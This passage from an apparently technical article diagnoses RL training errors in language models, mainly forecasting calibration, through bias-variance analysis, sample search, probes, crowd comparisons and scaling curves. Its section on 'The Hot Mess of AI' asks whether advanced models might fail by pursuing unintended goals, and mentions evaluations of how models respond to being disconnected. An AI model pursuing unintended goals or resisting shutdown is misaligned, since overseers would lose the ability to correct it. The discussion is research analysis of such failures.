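is positive. If 40% of samples are right and all the wrong ones agree, the value is −0.2, and more samples only entrench the error. If the most common wrong answer takes half of the wrong samples, the value is +0.1 and the vote succeeds.

Shen and Yao examined questions on which a vote over 20 samples had failed. The wrong samples often all gave the same answer, especially in larger models and in models tuned for reasoning. However, votes mostly fail when samples share the same wrong answer, so choosing these questions exaggerates how consistent models' errors are in general.

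### *The Hot Mess of AI*

*The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, separates bias from variance across whole benchmarks. The researchers wanted to know whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by acting inconsistently, which would appear as variance.

Let y be a list with a 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, f the probabilities from one sample, and f̄ their average over many samples. For the Brier score,

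average of |y − f|² = |y − f̄|² + average of |f̄ − f|².

The left side is the error, and the two terms on the right are the squared bias and the variance. The main analysis uses a version for the log score. In that version, f̄ is a geometric average, and Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are, replace the squares. "Error-incoherence" is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error.

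In statistics, variance usually comes from retraining the model. Here the model stays the same, and the variance comes from sampling and, on the multiple-choice tests, from changing the example questions in the prompt. A quirk of one training run therefore counts as bias, even if a second run would not repeat it.

The researchers took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, all released in 2025. The tasks were:

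- The multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU, where the target is the correct option.
- SWE-bench, in which agents repair software. The target is to pass every automated test.
- Questions about AI safety, such as how a model responds to being disconnected. Some had answer options and a target. For open-ended versions, the researchers measured only how much the meaning of the answers varied.
- A synthetic task, for which they trained networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function.

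The variance share rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions on all of these tasks. Hard questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also split the samples for each question at the median length. The longer half had a clearly higher variance share but about the same accuracy. A larger reasoning budget, however, slightly lowered the share for every model except Sonnet 4.

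Model size had no consistent effect on the share of error due to variance. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, both bias and variance fell. The variance share fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. In the synthetic task, bias fell faster than variance as networks grew. In an earlier survey included in the paper, people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models, and those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

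As theory predicts, averaging samples from o4-mini on GPQA reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of samples and did not change the bias. An agent can't average actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

The blog version of *The Hot Mess of AI*, published in February 2026, concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM objects that the variance share of an error doesn't measure the error's size. A simple case supports this. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Its squared bias is 2(1 − p)² and its variance is 2p(1 − p), so the variance share, or "incoherence", is p. If the model improves from 60% to 90%, its squared bias falls from 0.32 to 0.02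 and its variance from 0.48 to 0.18, but its incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

RobertM also argues that the paper overstated its results on model size. Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, replied that two of the three settings show a clear positive relationship. But those two are the survey and the synthetic task, and the results for language models are mixed. The revised blog post describes the relationship as inconsistent, which fits the evidence better. In the same discussion, an author conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing name for consistency of errors across samples. A commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to act randomly, so inconsistent behaviour is not always a failure.

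The result on reasoning length is firmer, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long argument could justify more answer options than a short one. The variance would then reflect the question more than the model. The small effect of larger reasoning budgets also suggests that length alone does not make errors inconsistent.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes further tests for agents. If repeating an instruction just before the decision removes an error, the agent had lost track of the instruction. If the error disappears when the agent has an explicit way to ask for more information, it had failed to look for information it needed. Nobody has run these tests on the study's data, but they would take few resources to run, and their results would point to different remedies.

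Classifying an error as bias does not show whether a reward can fix it. The paper divides bias into two gaps, one between the training objective and what developers intended, and another between the model's average behaviour and that objective. A better reward addresses only the first gap, and the study did not measure the two separately. A reward can also target variance, since the Brier score penalises it directly.

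### Searching many samples and reading a probe

If a model keeps giving a wrong answer, the developer can sample it hundreds of times to see whether the right answer ever appears, as in the pass@k experiments. If it appears occasionally, RL can reinforce it. If it never appears in n samples, its chance per sample is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), or about 0.3% for 1,024 samples. Changing only the reward is then unlikely to help unless training uses far more than n samples, and the developer should consider partial solutions, easier problems or new information.

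Lucky guesses can make a search misleading, and a small sample can easily miss rare solutions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 responses per question from a model before and after RL. In 12.7% of the later responses, the model used an approach absent from the earlier 16. But an approach with a 5% chance of appearing in each response will be missing from all 16 responses 44% of the time, so the model may already have been capable of many of these approaches before RL.

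A probe tests whether the model's activations contain a better estimate than the one the model states. If the probe is more accurate than the model's recalibrated confidence even among answers to the same question, where detecting the question's difficulty can't help, training the model to state the better estimate may remove the error.

### Comparing with the best known forecaster

If another forecaster does better with the same information, the error is reducible. This comparison can cost almost nothing when a prediction market already covers the questions, but it is expensive if people have to make new forecasts under controlled conditions.

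It is hard to ensure that a model and a human crowd have the same information. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, the crowd had a Brier score of 0.061, and the best recalibrated model scored 0.125. But the Polymarket data run from each market's opening to its close, so the crowd may have seen news that came out after the models' information ended, which could explain much of the gap. Giving the model the articles available to the crowd, or giving the crowd only the model's articles, would separate the effect of information from that of skill.

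The opposite result is weaker evidence. If the model matches the best known forecaster, both may be missing the same clue.

### Changing the algorithm and extending the training

Retraining takes more compute but tests causes directly. To test the algorithm, the developer keeps the reward, starting model, data and number of steps the same and changes one component, such as GRPO's division. If the error disappears, that component caused it. To test whether pretraining is the cause, the developer can similarly swap the fine-tuning data of two models. Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, and settings tuned for one algorithm can make the other perform worse.

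A developer can test whether training stopped too early by continuing it and plotting the error against compute. If the score keeps improving on training questions but not on held-out ones, more varied data should help. If both scores stop improving, the cause is more likely to be the algorithm, the model or the available information.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to read such curves. It fits the pass rate R on held-out questions to an S-shaped function of compute C,

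R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the level the curve approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A change that raises A lets the model reach a higher level, while a change in M or B only affects how quickly it gets there.

Early results may not distinguish the two. Suppose two training methods start at 30% with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 50% and M = 100, and the other has a ceiling of 70% and M = 250.

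| Compute | Ceiling of 50% | Ceiling of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| 100 | 40.0% | 41.4% |
| 1,000 | 48.2% | 62.0% |

At a compute of 100, the difference is about as large as the sampling error on 1,000 test questions, so a developer who stopped there could not tell which method had the higher ceiling. Cheng and colleagues found that the accuracy of predictions from fitted curves varied with the training data and the subject tested.

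### Proper-score training against an external calibrator

RL with a proper score may improve forecasts by teaching a model to judge events better, or only by correcting the scale of its numbers. To distinguish the two, the August 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* proposes comparing RL with an external calibrator, a separate program that adjusts the model's forecasts. Both should start from the same model and use the same data and compute. Otherwise researchers may credit RL with a correction that a much simpler tool could have made.

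Nobody has published this matched comparison, but *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* comes close. It tested two Qwen3 models and versions that other researchers had trained with RL to forecast. The reward for the 8-billion-parameter version combined accuracy with the Brier score, and the reward for the 32-billion-parameter version was the log score. The study also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model as a calibrator, which takes the question and the original forecast as input and learns from both outcomes and human forecasts.

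| Forecasts | 8B: Brier | AUROC | ECE | 32B: Brier | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.185 | 0.633 | 0.164 | 0.158 | 0.661 | 0.111 |
| Original, isotonic regression | 0.141 | 0.638 | 0.054 | 0.137 | 0.662 | 0.040 |
| RL | 0.157 | 0.663 | 0.084 | 0.137 | 0.677 | 0.046 |
| RL, isotonic regression | 0.139 | 0.665 | 0.044 | 0.134 | 0.677 | 0.037 |
| Original, trained calibrator | 0.137 | 0.673 | 0.050 | 0.133 | 0.686 | 0.046 |
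| RL, trained calibrator | 0.136 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.132 | 0.694 | 0.041 |

RL appears to improve the smaller model's Brier score by 0.028, but isotonic regression improves it by 0.044. When the versions with and without RL are both recalibrated this way, RL's advantage is only 0.002 for the smaller model and 0.003 for the larger one. Most of RL's benefit to the Brier score was therefore a change in the scale of the predicted probabilities. RL also taught the models something about which events were likelier, since the improvement in AUROC survives recalibration.

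The comparison gives the calibrators an advantage, because the researchers fitted them to questions from the same two sites as the test questions, while the RL models had learned mainly from questions generated from news articles. On questions from a third site, Kalshi, the smaller model scored 0.244 after RL and 0.258 with isotonic regression. For the larger model, the two scores were reversed. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.250.

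A calibrator that reads the question can also make its own forecasts. This one still scored 0.140 without any forecast from a larger model, so its success is poor evidence that the original model had a good estimate and misreported it.

A matched version would test the original model and the RL model, each with and without the calibrator. It would use the same resolved questions for RL and for fitting the calibrator. A simple calibrator needs far less compute than RL, so the spare compute could go to averaging more samples or training a larger calibrator. The difference between the two calibrated models would show what RL added beyond correcting the scale.

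### A worked diagnosis

In this hypothetical example, a forecasting model has a Brier score of 0.200, and its developer runs several of the tests on the same held-out questions.

| Forecast | Brier score | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability, one sample | 0.200 | |
| Recalibrated | 0.188 | 0.012 |
| Averaged over many samples and recalibrated | 0.180 | 0.008 |
| Probe | 0.172 | 0.008 |
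| Best human crowd | 0.150 | 0.022 |

The 0.012 of loss that recalibration removes comes from the scale of the stated probabilities. If the model was trained with the accuracy reward, the obvious remedy is to switch to a proper score. If it was already trained with a proper score, the developer should check the algorithm and the length of training before changing the reward.

The 0.008 that averaging removes is noise between samples. The developer can draw more samples at each use, or try to make single forecasts steadier with a suitable reward and a longer training run.

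The probe's lead of 0.008 suggests that the activations contain information missing from the stated probability. The developer should check that the lead is not due to chance before trying to get the model to report that information. If the difference in Brier score between the two forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, a test on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.003, so a gap of 0.008 would be fairly clear. On 200 questions, the same gap could easily be chance.

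The crowd's lead of 0.022 may come from news the model never saw or from better use of the same news. If the model's score improves from 0.180 to 0.160 when it receives the crowd's articles, most of the difference came from information the model lacked. A better forecaster might beat the crowd's 0.150, so that score shouldn't be treated as irreducible error.

The gains add up to 0.050 only because the table measures each one after applying the steps listed before it. Suppose averaging without recalibration would give 0.190. The gain from averaging would then be 0.010 if it came first, but only 0.008 after recalibration, because both steps make extreme forecasts more moderate.

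The probe and the crowd also make their own forecasts rather than correcting the model's, so the gaps between the scores don't measure the share of the error that each remedy would remove. The probe may use information that the model's stated probability lacks and miss information that the stated probability reflects. Combining the two could then score 0.167, better than either alone. Combining the model and the crowd could beat 0.150 for the same reason.

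### Matching symptoms to remedies

An error can have several sources at once, so the table lists only the likeliest source for each symptom.

| Symptom | Test | Likely source | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence in every answer | Calculate the expected reward | Reward ignores confidence | Add a proper score to the accuracy reward |
| Forecasts drift to 0% or 100% under a proper score | Simulate the algorithm, then retrain without the division | Learning algorithm | Remove the division |
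| Good ranking but wrong percentages | Recalibrate on held-out questions | Reward, algorithm or short training | Recalibrate, or train longer on a proper score |
| Forecasts vary between samples | Average many samples | Noise | Pool samples or train for steadier forecasts |
| Right answer never appears | Search hundreds of samples | Nothing for RL to reinforce | Partial solutions, easier problems or new data |
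| Probe beats recalibrated confidence | Compare answers to the same question | Unreported information | Train the model to state the estimate |
| Calibration fails on new kinds of questions | Test out of domain | Questions the reward never scored | Train on a wider range |
| Error still shrinking when training ends | Extend training and fit the curve | Too little training | More steps or data |
| Another forecaster does better with the same documents | Match the information | Model or training | Larger model or different training |
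| No forecaster does better with the same documents | Add new information | Missing evidence or chance | Search tools or new data |

### What a failed training run leaves open

If a developer replaces the accuracy reward with a proper score and the error is unchanged after 200 training steps, that reward has failed with that model, data, algorithm and budget. Another reward might succeed under the same conditions, as the log score did where Beta(8,8) failed. A longer run might also work, as the two curves above illustrate. The algorithm may also be the obstacle, as GRPO's division was for Wu and colleagues.

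When RL fails to remove an error, a planted error can help show why. The developer could fine-tune a copy of the model to add 20 points to every stated confidence, then give it the same RL. If the run does not remove the planted error, it was too short or too weak to test the original one. If it removes only the planted error, the original is harder to correct with that reward.

Another check is supervised training on correct examples. If the model learns the right behaviour from the same questions and keeps it on new ones, it can produce that behaviour, and RL is failing to find or reinforce it. If supervised training fails too, the cause may be the model's limited capacity or missing information in the questions.

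The training logs can reveal another obstacle, a large share of zero-advantage groups, in which every sampled response earns the same reward. If the developer adds a few better responses and the original reward then removes the error, the problem was sampling. If no such obstacle appears, showing that reward can't fix the error requires runs with several different proper scoring rules, a range of budgets and several seeds, and the curves from those runs must flatten at the same level.

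The only way to show that no reward or training method can fix an error is to show that the model's input is identical for questions with different outcomes. Real questions rarely repeat exactly, so in practice the case that an error is irreducible depends on how many strong forecasters have worked from the same documents and failed to do better.
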